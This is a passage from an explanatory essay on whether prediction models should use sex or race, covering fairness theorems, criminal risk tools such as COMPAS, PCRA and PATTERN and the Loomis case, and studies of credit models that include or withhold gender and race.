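The average error falls from six points to about 1.4 in each group. With a threshold of 20%, the court now releases about 79% of the women and detains almost all the men, which is much closer to the aware model's result. But the model does this by inferring sex. The 21% of women who stay in jail are those whose files look most like men's, although their risk is the same 18% as the other women's. Anyone who defends blindness by citing a blind model's accuracy should check whether that accuracy comes from proxies, because if it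 does, the decisions still depend on sex.

### Whether a wish for fairness should change the prediction

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that it is a mistake to alter a prediction to make it fair, for instance by removing race from it, as many proposals for fair algorithms do. Their main result is that a preference for fairness should change only how a college or employer uses its predictions, not how it estimates them. For example, it could set different thresholds for different groups.

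Suppose a college with 1,000 places cares about its students' grades and about how many of them come from a disadvantaged group. If it gives that group 100 places, the best class consists of the 100 members with the highest expected grades and the 900 applicants from outside the group with the highest expected grades. If it gives the group 200 places, it goes further down the group's ranking and less far down the other. Whatever number it prefers, it wants both rankings to be as accurate as possible. Removing race from the inputs can make the rankings less accurate, and can never make them more accurate if the college knows the true relationship between the inputs and grades.

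If withholding race shifts every prediction in a group by the same amount, the ranking within that group would stay the same, and separate thresholds for each group would fully undo the damage. The theorem therefore matters most when inputs mean different things in different groups, or when the proportion of people from each group varies with the features.

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, prove a related result: a planner who gives more weight to a disadvantaged group's outcomes should lower the admission threshold for that group but leave the predictions unchanged. Suppose the planner counts a success by a disadvantaged student as 1.2 successes, and the last other applicant admitted has a 60% chance of success. The planner should then admit disadvantaged applicants whose chance is at least 50%, because 1.2 × 50% = 60%.

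Both results assume that the decision-maker shares society's goals, that everyone agrees on which outcome to predict, and that group membership may be used in both the predictions and the thresholds. Rambachan and colleagues cite the dispute over whether to predict medical cost or health, which Obermeyer's study exposed, as an example of disagreement about the outcome. They allow for errors in the recorded outcome, but the planner must then correct the predictions using beliefs about how the records differ from the truth.

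Their advice also changes when employers make the decisions and some want to discriminate. If people decide without algorithms, the best regulation in the model resembles existing law, including a ban on using the protected characteristic directly. The theorem justifies lifting that ban and letting employers use every predictive characteristic only if they rely on algorithms and fully disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule.

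### The college admissions test

Kleinberg and colleagues tested their argument on a national survey that followed American students from eighth grade in 1988 until 2000. The sample, described in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, contained 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. About 18% of the white students and 31% of the Black students had a college grade-point average (GPA) below 2.75.

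The researchers used three models to predict this outcome from grades, test scores and other high school information. The first model did not use race. The second used race to adjust the inputs so that their averages were equal for Black and white students, and the third used race as an input. The researchers then simulated a college that admits half the sample. For each model, they ranked Black and white students on separate lists and varied how far down each list the college admitted students.

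If the college accepts a class in which 14% of students have a GPA below 2.75, the class is 7% Black with the blind model, 11% with the adjusted inputs and 19% with the aware model. The shares differ because school results predict college grades differently for Black and white students. The blind model placed some Black students in the second-riskiest tenth of the sample, while the aware model correctly placed them in the safest tenth.

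The rise from 7% to 19% probably exaggerates how much better the aware model predicts. Black students are about 10% of the sample and the college admits half the sample, so a class that included all of them would be only about 20% Black, ignoring any survey weights. A 19% share means admitting roughly 450 of the 469 Black students. A college using the blind model could admit almost the same 450, and it would rank white students similarly because they supply 90% of the data. Its class would then have only slightly more low grades than the aware model's class. A small gain in accuracy can therefore look like a large gain in diversity when admitting more Black students adds few low grades.

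The college also uses race to draw up separate lists in all three cases, so the test compares ways of predicting rather than a fully blind process with a fully aware one. American colleges can no longer draw up such lists because, as Corbett-Davies and Goel note, the US Supreme Court barred the explicit consideration of race in admissions in 2023. With one threshold for everyone, a college could admit fewer Black students using an aware model than a blind one if the aware model predicted lower grades for them.

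By contrast, ACT (2025), which runs a widely used college admissions test, concludes that leaving race and ethnicity out of models of success in college introduces no notable bias and may make them fairer. ACT recommends that colleges combine school grades with its test scores, so it has a commercial interest in the question. Its conclusion is still compatible with the theorem, since withholding race does little harm to predictions where race adds little to the other inputs.

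### Whether blind rules could do better on every goal

Corbett-Davies and Goel extended their paper in 2023 with three co-authors and added a general theorem about blinding. It covers decisions with an agreed threshold and no limit on how many people can be selected, such as whether to offer a patient a medical test. They prove that no blind rule is optimal if some people have risks close to the threshold, whether or not the estimate uses the sensitive attribute, and if people with the same blind score still differ in their full risk. A blind rule then treats some people alike even though their full risks fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The theorem does not establish how large the loss is, and Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that it can be smaller than one might expect and that the legal, political and social benefits of blinding may outweigh it.

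People often do not agree on a single goal. Members of a college admissions committee may want both academic preparation and diversity but disagree about their relative importance. A policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if every member of the committee would prefer some other feasible policy. For example, suppose a court must detain 500 of the 1,000 defendants and can consider only their records, which are identical, so it draws lots. It would detain about 250 men and 250 women and prevent about 120 rearrests. If it also considered sex and detained 450 men and no women, it would prevent about 135 rearrests with 50 fewer people in jail.

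Corbett-Davies and Goel prove that several fairness rules almost always lead to dominated policies. These include counterfactual fairness, the standard that Kusner and colleagues' blind insurer failed, and a variant that blocks only some of the routes by which race affects decisions. Both are stricter than withholding the attribute because they also restrict its indirect effects, and the theorem does not cover withholding alone. Corbett-Davies and Goel also show that any policy that is not dominated must apply a threshold within each group to a ranking that the whole committee accepts. A blind rule may meet this condition if it ranks the members of each group correctly, but it will usually fail if it does not.

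The stricter rules can have odd results. Suppose that race affects schooling and therefore test scores, and that an applicant of a different race might have had any other score. One version of the rule requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal an average of the chances of people in the other group, taken over all their scores. The applicant with the highest chance can meet this requirement only if everyone in the other group has the same chance. Applying the rule to that group then requires everyone in the first group to have that chance too, so the college has to admit students by lottery. In a simulation with a million invented applicants and places for a quarter of them, other policies produced a class that was both more diverse and better prepared. The rule does not force a lottery if a change of race would move every score by the same number of points.

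These conclusions assume that committee members agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on which applicants they would admit if places were unlimited, though members may differ about how much diversity is worth. The theorems also assume that the true risks are known, whereas a real designer has to estimate them from limited and possibly inaccurate records. "Almost always" refers to all mathematically possible populations, not to a count of real courts or colleges, and the exceptions are so rare that a small random change to the population would remove them.

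Detaining 450 men is better than the lottery if the court's only goals are to prevent rearrests and keep fewer people in jail. But it also raises the number of detained men who would not have been rearrested if released, from about 175 to 315. If the court counts this as a separate harm, the change is not an improvement on every goal.

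## Risk scores for women and Black defendants in criminal justice

Like the women in the invented examples so far, female defendants in many parts of the United States are less likely to be rearrested than men of similar age, criminal history and drug use, according to Corbett-Davies and Goel. A risk score that leaves out sex therefore tends to overstate women's risk. Leaving out race has less consistent effects. Relative to white people, one federal tool overstates Black people's risk of arrest for any crime and understates their risk of arrest for a violent one.

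### Women and men with the same score

COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, rates defendants from one to ten using their criminal file and an interview. Corbett-Davies and Goel plotted how often defendants in Broward County, Florida, reoffended at each score. The scores there did not depend on sex. Fewer than 50% of the women who scored seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five, and this two-point difference held across the scale.

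Suppose a judge in the county detained everyone who scored seven or more. A woman who scored seven would stay in jail and a man who scored six would go home, although the man would be more likely to reoffend. Subtracting two points from every woman's score would remove most of the problem. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a rule that considers sex could detain fewer people, particularly women, and protect the public equally well. They projected this from past records and did not observe a court that changed its rule.

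Federal probation officers use a different tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which also leaves out sex. They complete it when someone starts probation or supervised release, and use it to decide who gets intensive services and what those services should address. *Gender, Risk Assessment, and Sanctioning* (Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp, 2016) tested the PCRA on 14,310 federal offenders. *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*, a Palo Alto University summary for clinicians, reports the main results. Among people who scored from 10 to 12, which counts as "moderate" risk, women had a 37% chance of reoffending and men 52%. At the same score, men were 1.53 times as likely as women to be arrested for any crime, and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent crime.

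A blind prediction averages the two groups' risks, so its error for women is large when they are a small minority. With nine men for every woman at the moderate level, the prediction would be 50.5%, 13.5 percentage points too high for the women and 1.5 points too low for the men.

The PCRA predicted arrests strongly for both sexes but still overestimated women's risk. A score can rank people correctly within each sex even when the same score corresponds to different risks for women and men. The relationship between score and arrest had a similar form for both sexes, so the correction is simple. Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp recommend keeping the score and interpreting it differently for each sex.

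Women already scored lower on the PCRA than men, by about a third of a standard deviation on average, entirely because men had longer criminal records. Criminal history therefore captured part of the difference between the sexes, but left a gap of 15 points at the moderate level. The researchers warned that few other tools had been tested this way, and they did not know whether tools that include sex overstate women's risk any less.

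### Separate scales for men and women

Some governments have responded by including sex in the risk assessment. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, Wisconsin uses sex-specific assessments so that judges do not rely on inflated estimates for women. The state's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, keeps the formula secret, so outsiders cannot see exactly how it uses sex.

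The federal Bureau of Prisons publishes the formula for PATTERN, the tool it uses to score prisoners under the First Step Act of 2018. PATTERN has separate scales for men and women. For each sex, a "general" scale predicts any arrest or return to federal custody within three years of release, excluding arrests for most traffic offences, and a "violent" scale predicts arrest for a violent crime. The US Government Accountability Office explains in *Federal Prisons* (January 2026) that the men's and women's models differ because risk factors vary between the sexes. The current version of PATTERN dates from May 2022.

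The scoring guide is in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). These are some of the points it assigns:

| Item | Men, general | Women, general | Men, violent | Women, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 26 | 35 | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| Most serious criminal history category | 40 | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| Current violent offence | 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
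| High school qualification | −2 | −6 | −2 | −2 |
| Completed residential drug treatment | −4 | −6 | −2 | −2 |
| Highest score that counts as low risk | 39 | 38 | 24 | 11 |

PATTERN weights individual factors differently for men and women, rather than only adding a fixed number of points for men. A high school qualification lowers a woman's general score by three times as many points as a man's, and a current violent offence raises a woman's general score by much less than a man's.

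One example is a 35-year-old prisoner with a high school diploma, an untreated drug problem and a criminal history in the fourth of six categories. The prisoner has no record of violence, escapes or misconduct and has completed no programmes. On the general scale, a man with this file scores 43 (medium risk) and a woman scores 36 (low risk). Both are low risk on the violent scale.

The difference can affect how long they stay in prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, and those who remain at minimum or low risk on both scales over two assessments earn 15. Once the higher rate applies, the woman can earn about 60 more days of credit a year than the man. GAO adds that prisoners at medium or high risk must petition the warden to have their credits applied.

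The institute tested the scales on 35,136 men and 5,157 women who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. Within three years, 46.8% of the men and 31.4% of the women had reoffended by the general measure. The rates at each risk level were closer:

| General risk level | Men who reoffended | Women who reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Low | 31.4% | 33.7% |
| Medium | 58.9% | 55.8% |
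| High | 77.5% | 69.7% |

At the low and medium levels, the sexes differ by about two or three percentage points, compared with 15 for moderate scores on the blind PCRA. This suggests that separate scales can largely fix the overestimate. However, the two tools have different inputs and the two studies followed different people, so scoring the same women on the men's scale would be a cleaner test. Separate scales work less well at the high-risk level of the violent scale, where 38.7% of men but only 21.4% of women had a violent arrest. The institute counted only 56 women at that level, so the women's figure is uncertain.

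Better calibration did not equalise error rates between men and women. Among people who did not reoffend, the general scale had rated 29% of the men and 11% of the women as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 30% of the men and 64% of the women as minimum or low risk. We should expect such gaps when base rates differ, according to the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues.

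### What the court decided in *State v. Loomis*

Eric Loomis thought a risk score had counted against him because he was a man. Wisconsin prosecutors accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS, the tool that produced the score, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the score along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision. The two sentences came to 11 years, six of them in confinement.

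In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that the use of a COMPAS risk score at his sentencing violated his right to due process because he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, because the score described a group and so denied him an individualized sentence, and because the assessment improperly used gender. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments but limited how judges may use COMPAS. It upheld the sentence because the trial judge had independent reasons for it and the score had not decided the outcome.

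The court held that considering gender makes a risk tool more accurate because men reoffend more often than women, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). It also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his gender. MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016) reports that both sides accepted that men reoffend more often on average.

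The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said the tool counted it as a risk factor, while the state said the tool only compared each offender with others of the same sex. Under the state's account, the tool might not correct the overestimate for women at all. If a score of seven means that a woman is in the seventh decile of risk among women, it represents a lower risk than a man's seven. A judge who treats the two scores alike will still be too harsh on her.

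The court did not decide whether the tool violated the Equal Protection Clause, which restricts how governments may classify people, because Loomis had not argued that it did. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, by Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, explains the tests that would apply in a future challenge. A government that classifies people by sex needs an important purpose, and the classification must be substantially related to it. For race, the purpose must be compelling and the policy narrowly tailored to it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case, so the Wisconsin ruling stands. It permits the state's judges to see a score that considers sex, within limits, but does not require such scores or establish that a race-aware score would be lawful.

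### The objection to sentencing by sex

The legal scholar Sonja Starr had argued against such tools two years earlier, in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014). She held that basing sentences on sex or on social and economic circumstances violates equal protection, and that scientific language only makes the discrimination look respectable. Under such tools, a man would spend longer in prison than a woman with the same record because of how other men behave.

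The Supreme Court has rejected accurate generalisations about the sexes before. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma defended a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state's figures showed that police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women. The Court struck down the law, partly because being male was such a poor guide to who would drive drunk. Sex is more useful for predicting reoffending among people with moderate PCRA scores, where the rate is 52% for men and 37% for women, but 48% of those men would still not reoffend.

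Starr also disputes the practical case for the tools. She argues that their predictions about individuals are very imprecise and that less discriminatory tools would probably work as well. She also argues that the tools estimate only how high a defendant's risk is, when a sentencing judge needs to know how a longer or shorter sentence would change it. Her experiment with fictional cases suggested that seeing a risk score leads people to give risk more weight relative to other reasons for punishment.

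Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp reply that ignoring sex can itself discriminate against women. They accept that risk is irrelevant to how much blame an offender deserves, but consider it directly relevant to preventing crime. They also draw on Frase and colleagues (2015), who think it may be fair to reduce sentences for lower-risk women as long as men's sentences remain proportionate to their current offences and earlier convictions.

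The reply is more persuasive where officials will use a risk score anyway. In the example with nine men for every woman, adding sex to the model raises the men's predicted risk only slightly and lowers the women's by far more. But the reply does not answer Starr's objection to using these predictions in sentencing at all, and a court that stopped using them would have no overestimate of women's risk to correct. Many people share her discomfort with using sex to predict risk. In a survey reported in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), only 17.5% of participants thought a tool for predicting reoffending should use it.

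### Whether a criminal record is weaker evidence for Black defendants

The case for using race rests on possible bias in criminal records rather than a difference in behaviour. Nyarko and colleagues summarise the legal scholar Sandra Mayson's argument that if police treat Black people differently, earlier arrests and convictions may be relatively weak evidence of whether a Black defendant will reoffend. A model that gives everyone's record the same weight would then overstate Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants'. Like the earlier example of false arrests, this argument identifies a possible error but does not establish that real tools make it.

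Although PCRA scores need to be interpreted differently for men and women, they do not appear to need different interpretations for Black and white offenders. In a sample of more than 34,000 people, Skeem and Lowenkamp found that a given score corresponded to roughly the same probability of rearrest for both racial groups. Black offenders had modestly higher scores on average, mostly because of their criminal histories, so some uses of the tool could affect them more.

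The results for PATTERN, which does not use race, are mixed. The National Institute of Justice reports outcomes by race at each risk level, and the percentages below come from its counts for men over three years.

| Risk level | White men, general | Black men, general | White men, violent | Black men, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 12% | 7% | 1% | 2% |
| Low | 32% | 30% | 9% | 12% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 19% | 24% |
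| High | 80% | 76% | 32% | 43% |

Black men reoffended less often than white men at every level of the general scale but more often at every level of the violent scale. Because people at the same level can have different scores, the institute also compared men with equal scores. Among men with equal scores, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men to reoffend by the general measure but 4.9 points more likely to have a violent arrest.

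The general scale also overstates Black women's risk by 7.9 points relative to white women with the same score. Black and white women left prison with almost identical average scores (20.5 and 20.3), but 26.6% of the Black women reoffended, compared with 34.2% of the white women. Separate scales for men and women did not prevent this, because the tool still combines women of all races.

The overestimate on the general scale fits Mayson's conclusion, but the details do not fit her mechanism especially well. If each item on a Black defendant's record were weaker evidence of risk, reoffending should rise less steeply with the score among Black people than among white people, and the overestimate should grow as records get longer. The institute found no significant difference between Black and white people in the link between score and reoffending on the general scales, which suggests a fairly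 uniform shift in risk. This test is indirect because the score combines criminal history with age, conduct in prison and other items. A direct test would let only the weight on criminal history vary by race.

A race-aware version of PATTERN would be more accurate, but it would help some disadvantaged groups and hurt others. It would probably lower Black people's general scores and raise their violent scores. The net effect on their time credits is hard to predict, because prisoners need a low level on both scales to earn the higher rate. The race-aware version would also raise scores for Native Americans, whose general risk the current tool understates by 12.5 points for men and 11.1 for women relative to white people with the same score.

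The institute calls these racial differences its leading concern about PATTERN, but the remedies it describes do not add race as an input to the model. In 2022 the attorney general changed the score ranges for the general risk levels, which reduced the tool's racial impact. The Bureau of Prisons is also trying to collect data on reconvictions, which might replace rearrests as the outcome the tool predicts and reduce label bias.

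### What happens when a model uses race

*Using algorithms to address trade-offs inherent in predicting recidivism* (Skeem and Lowenkamp, 2020) compares several ways of handling race when predicting arrest for a violent crime. The study used PCRA data on a matched sample of 67,784 Black and white people under federal supervision. One approach omitted race, another statistically removed its effects, and a third let the model use it. All of the models ranked people about equally well, although the correlation between scores and race ranged from zero to 0.21. Letting the model use race could give the best calibration and the smallest imbalance in error rates.

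Better calibration can raise scores for Black people as well as lower them. When a tool that omits race understates a group's recorded risk, as PATTERN's violent scale does for Black men, correcting it raises the group's scores. Skeem and Lowenkamp's findings support using race to make predictions more accurate, which is a different goal from reducing detention.

In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) proposed two ways to stop inputs such as criminal history from acting as proxies for race. The first fits a model with race included, then gives everyone the same average value for race when making predictions. The second fits the model to white defendants only, then applies it to everyone. In simulations with data from New York City's pretrial system, both methods detained substantially fewer Black defendants than commonly used algorithms that exclude race.

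Neither method uses a defendant's own race in the decision. To see why this matters, suppose there are equal numbers of Black and white defendants, and 75% of the Black defendants and 25% of the white defendants have heavy records. The recorded risk for white defendants is 10% with a light record and 30% with a heavy one. For Black defendants, it is 20% with a light record and 40% with a heavy one.

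| Model | Light record | Heavy record | Average for Black defendants | Average for white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 12.5% | 37.5% | 31.25% | 18.75% |
| Uses each defendant's race | 20% if Black, 10% if white | 40% if Black, 30% if white | 35% | 15% |
| Averages race out | 15% | 35% | 30% | 20% |
| Fitted to white defendants only | 10% | 30% | 25% | 15% |

A heavy criminal record adds 20 points to anyone's risk, but the blind model, which isn't given race, adds 25 because the record also acts as a proxy for race. Yang and Dobbie's methods remove the extra five points. The model that uses each defendant's race also removes them, but it adds 10 points for every Black defendant, so Black defendants' average score is higher than under the blind model.

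With only one input, all the models except the one that uses race rank defendants in the same order, so they would detain the same people if the number of places in jail were fixed. With many inputs, the methods can change the order by giving less weight to inputs that are correlated with race. The extra weight that the blind model gives these inputs counts against Black defendants only if their recorded risk is higher than that of white defendants with the same inputs. Yang and Dobbie found that it did count against them in New York, so a model that also used each defendant's race would probably have raised Black defendants' scores there.

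Sex-specific scores help women by making predictions more accurate, but in the example, averaging race out helps Black defendants by making their predictions less accurate. It gives them an average risk of 30% when their recorded risk is 35%. Supporters need a further reason to accept this error, such as distrust of the recorded outcomes or a view that Black defendants should not be disadvantaged by a racial difference in risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that if an attribute adds no predictive power, a model fitted to white men alone can be used for everyone. Race does add predictive power in this example, so a model fitted only to white defendants understates Black defendants' recorded risk by 10 percentage points.

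### From better predictions to time in custody

The studies of COMPAS, the PCRA and PATTERN compare people's risk scores with what they later did. They do not measure how detention or sentences changed when officials started using a tool that uses sensitive attributes. Yang and Dobbie's detention figures come from simulations that assume judges follow the algorithm.

PATTERN could in principle provide such a measurement, because officials use it to decide how fast prisoners earn credits. But the Federal Bureau of Prisons started using it in January 2020, after everyone in the institute's study had left prison, so the researchers calculated the scores from old files. The institute planned to study people released the next year, some of whom may have left early because of their scores, but expected the pandemic to complicate the results. The latest revalidation the bureau lists is the August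 2024 study.

Administrative problems can also keep a woman whose score falls from medium to low risk from going home sooner. GAO found that the bureau assessed only about 75% of 57,902 new prisoners within its 28-day target, and that late assessments can delay the higher rate of credit. It also found that the bureau generally applied all credits towards supervised release but not towards moves to home confinement or residential reentry centres.

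The effect of a sex-specific tool in court depends on how judges already use risk scores. The judge in Loomis's case said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the COMPAS score. Corbett-Davies and Goel report anecdotal evidence that some judges mentally lower women's scores when making pretrial decisions. A sex-specific tool would change little for a judge who already lowers them by about the right amount and stops once the tool makes the correction. A judge who kept lowering the corrected scores would underestimate women's risk.

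## Credit models with and without gender and race

Many online lenders let a model approve and price loans with no human involved, so nobody can correct the model's errors before an offer is made, as a judge can when reading a risk score. US credit law bars lenders from basing decisions on race or sex, so these models don't receive either attribute. Two studies used lenders' records to estimate the effect of adding such attributes. Both found that women would be refused less often, and the one that also examined race found that Black applicants would be refused more often.

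### Three sets of rules on gender

In 2019 Apple Card was criticized for refusing to raise a woman's credit limit while giving her husband, whose credit record was worse, a limit 20 times higher. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* recounts that New York's financial regulator found no violation of fair lending law, because the company had not used gender data to develop its model. But a model developed without gender data can still misjudge women, and one couple's experience is not enough to tell whether Apple Card's model did.

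In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) ran a simulation using public records from Home Credit, a global online lender. They trained models on these records to decide who should get a loan under three sets of rules.

| Gender data | May the lender collect it? | May the lending model use it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected and used | Yes | Yes | Singapore |
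| Collected but not used | Yes | No | European Union |
| Not collected | No | No | United States, except mortgages |

The study simulated what the models would have decided about past borrowers, without changing any lender's practice or any applicant's outcome. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias* puts the number of borrowers at more than 300,000. The records leave out people who never got a loan, so we can't tell from the simulation how the models would have treated them.

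Kelley and colleagues measured discrimination by positive predictive value, the share of approved applicants who repay. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender may be holding women to a stricter standard. Withholding gender increased discrimination on this measure by nearly 2.8 times and reduced profit by about 0.25%. In one simulation, letting the models use gender cut women's rejection rates by 30 to 50% and left men's unchanged.

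INSEAD Knowledge illustrates the result with an example about work experience. Suppose a woman with three years of experience is as safe a borrower as a man with five, and both are just above the lender's threshold for approval. A model that isn't given gender averages over men and women. About 80% of lenders' records worldwide are of men, so the error from averaging mainly affects women, and the model rejects this woman.

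Kelley and colleagues found that this explanation fits older statistical models, such as logistic regression, better than it fits machine learning. Developers of machine learning models usually construct many new inputs from the raw data and keep the ones that improve predictions. Some inputs help only in combination with gender, so when gender is missing, developers drop those inputs too. Even so, the machine learning models discriminated less than logistic regression did and were more profitable.

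One of the remedies they tested supports this explanation. A lender that operates in several countries could train a second model to guess an applicant's gender from the other inputs, in a country that allows it. The guesses were up to 91% accurate. Giving the lending model the guessed gender reduced discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. Yet the guess is calculated from inputs the blind model could already use, so an ideal blind model would gain no accuracy from it. The improvement suggests much of the harm came from how the blind model was built, not from a lack of information about gender.

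Where the law allows lenders to collect gender but not to use it in decisions, they can rebalance the training data by adding records of women or dropping records of men. This also reduced discrimination, but it lowered profit. In the example, the rebalanced model would accept everyone with three years of experience, including men who are too risky.

The figure of 2.8 is hard to interpret because it is a ratio. The gap in repayment rates could have grown from half a point to 1.4 points, or from five points to 14. A more basic problem is that repayment rates can differ even when a lender holds everyone to the same standard. Suppose a lender knows everyone's risk exactly and lends to anyone whose risk of default is 10% or less. Half of the approved women have a risk of 2% and half have a risk of 8%, while all of the approved men have a risk of 8%. Then 5% of the women and 8% of the men default.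 An average over all approved borrowers is therefore a poor guide to the treatment of those near the threshold, a problem economists call inframarginality. It matters less in a comparison between legal regimes, because the same people appear in all three, and the fall in women's rejection rates supports the same conclusion.

### The profit test

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, largely avoided this problem by comparing how much a lender earned from each group. The idea comes from the economist Gary Becker. A lender that prices loans accurately charges riskier borrowers enough extra interest to cover their extra defaults, so it should earn about the same from every group. If it earns more from one group, it has charged that group too much for its risk.

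For example, suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $1,000, each due in a single payment, and wants to earn 8%. Its blind model predicts a 10% risk of default for everyone, so it charges 20% interest, since 90% of $1,200 is $1,080. If the women's actual risk is 9% and the men's is 11%, the lender earns 9.2% on loans to women and 6.8% on loans to men. Interest rates based on the actual risks would have been about 18.7% for women and 21.3% for men.

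Real borrowers repay monthly, and some repay early or stop partway. Coots and colleagues therefore used the internal rate of return, which is the annual rate *r* that solves

*L* = Σ *C*ₜ / (1 + *r*)ᵗ,

where *L* is the amount lent and *C*ₜ is the repayment received after *t* years. They pooled each group's loans into one stream of payments and calculated its return.

The data came from a large US online platform that approves and prices personal loans automatically. They covered 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and included every risk variable in the platform's model, which outside researchers rarely get to see.

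| Borrowers | Default rate | Average annual percentage rate (APR) | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3% to 8.8% |

Women and men paid almost the same interest, although men defaulted more often. Black borrowers paid more than white borrowers, but the gap was too small to cover the difference in defaults. They also paid slightly less than Hispanic borrowers, who defaulted less often. The platform therefore favoured Black borrowers relative to their risk, although an auditor who compared only interest rates, as many do, would conclude that it disadvantaged them.

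The simplest version of the test assumes that a lender wants the same return from everyone. This platform aims for higher returns on riskier loans, so it would intentionally earn less from safer groups. Men and Black borrowers were among the riskiest groups, and the platform had set some of its highest return targets for them, so its pricing policy should have made them slightly more profitable.

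Borrowers' own choices could also produce a gap. If men and Black borrowers shopped around more and accepted only cheap offers, the platform would earn less from them even if its risk estimates were accurate. Coots and colleagues checked this with a second dataset of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. They estimated what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested, and found the same pattern.

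A third possibility is that the platform charged some people more because they were willing to pay more. US courts have accepted only differences in creditworthiness as a justification for charging protected groups different prices, so the test should detect a gap caused by willingness to pay.

The test covers prices but not refusals. A lender could turn away Black applicants at random, accurately price the loans it makes and still earn the same return from every group.

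### Rebuilding the model with race and gender

To find out why the returns differed, Coots and colleagues wanted to compare the platform's risk scores with actual defaults. The platform would not release the scores, so they built their own blind model from the same inputs. This model was well calibrated for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men. It clearly underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women.

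The platform's own score probably has the same errors. The platform's interest rates should rise with its estimate of risk, so if those estimates were accurate, people who pay the same rate should default about equally often. But at any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

Coots and colleagues then trained an aware model, which was well calibrated for every group. It was hardly better at ranking borrowers. If we pick one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, the blind model gives the defaulter the higher risk 66.5% of the time and the aware model 66.7% of the time. A lender that judged models only by this figure would see almost no difference between them, but switching models would change who gets a loan:

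| Applicants | Change in approval rate | Change in average APR |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +1.5 points | About zero |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Black | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | +1 point | About zero |

These results are also simulated. Applied to the 2021 to 2023 applications, they would mean roughly 810 more approvals for women and 680 fewer for Black applicants. For a Black borrower who still got a three-year loan of $7,500 at around 27% interest, an extra 0.8 percentage points would cost about $115 in total. Women's average rate barely moves, even though the blind model overestimates their risk, possibly because the newly approved women are close to the cut-off and would pay high rates, offsetting reductions for other women.

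The gain for women looks much smaller than in the Home Credit simulation. An increase of 1.5 points in approvals would cut rejections by 30% only if the platform had been rejecting just 5% of women. However, the two studies find errors in the same direction, as does other research that Coots and colleagues cite. That research finds that credit scores overestimate women's risk among subprime borrowers and underestimate the risk of Black consumers and minority business owners. The size of the errors may still be quite different at other lenders.

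Withholding race and gender from the same model thus hurt women and helped Black borrowers. These effects oppose each other for Black women, so the net effect on them is unclear. Within each racial group, the platform earned more from women than from men, but Coots and colleagues do not report how adding race and gender to the model would change approvals for Black women.

Whether the aware model is fairer depends on the standard. If fairness means that equally risky people pay the same price, the aware model is fairer to everyone. If it means improving disadvantaged groups' access to credit, the aware model is better for women and worse for Black applicants. Antisubordination would therefore support using gender in this model but not race, unless being refused a loan is good for the applicants. It might be good for those who would have defaulted and damaged their credit record, but those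 who would have repaid would have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate or go without.

This choice also depends on what causes the errors. Coots and colleagues could not identify the cause, but they suggest that groups may differ in access to relatives and friends who can help with a payment in a bad month. If that is the reason, a lender that prices loans accurately charges Black borrowers more because their relatives and friends have less money to lend. A lender might prefer to measure this support directly and leave race out, but it is not clear which inputs would measure it or how to collect them.

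### Inferring race from a surname and an address

The platform could not ask applicants for their race, so it estimated it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method starts with census figures on the racial makeup of people with a given surname and adjusts them for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

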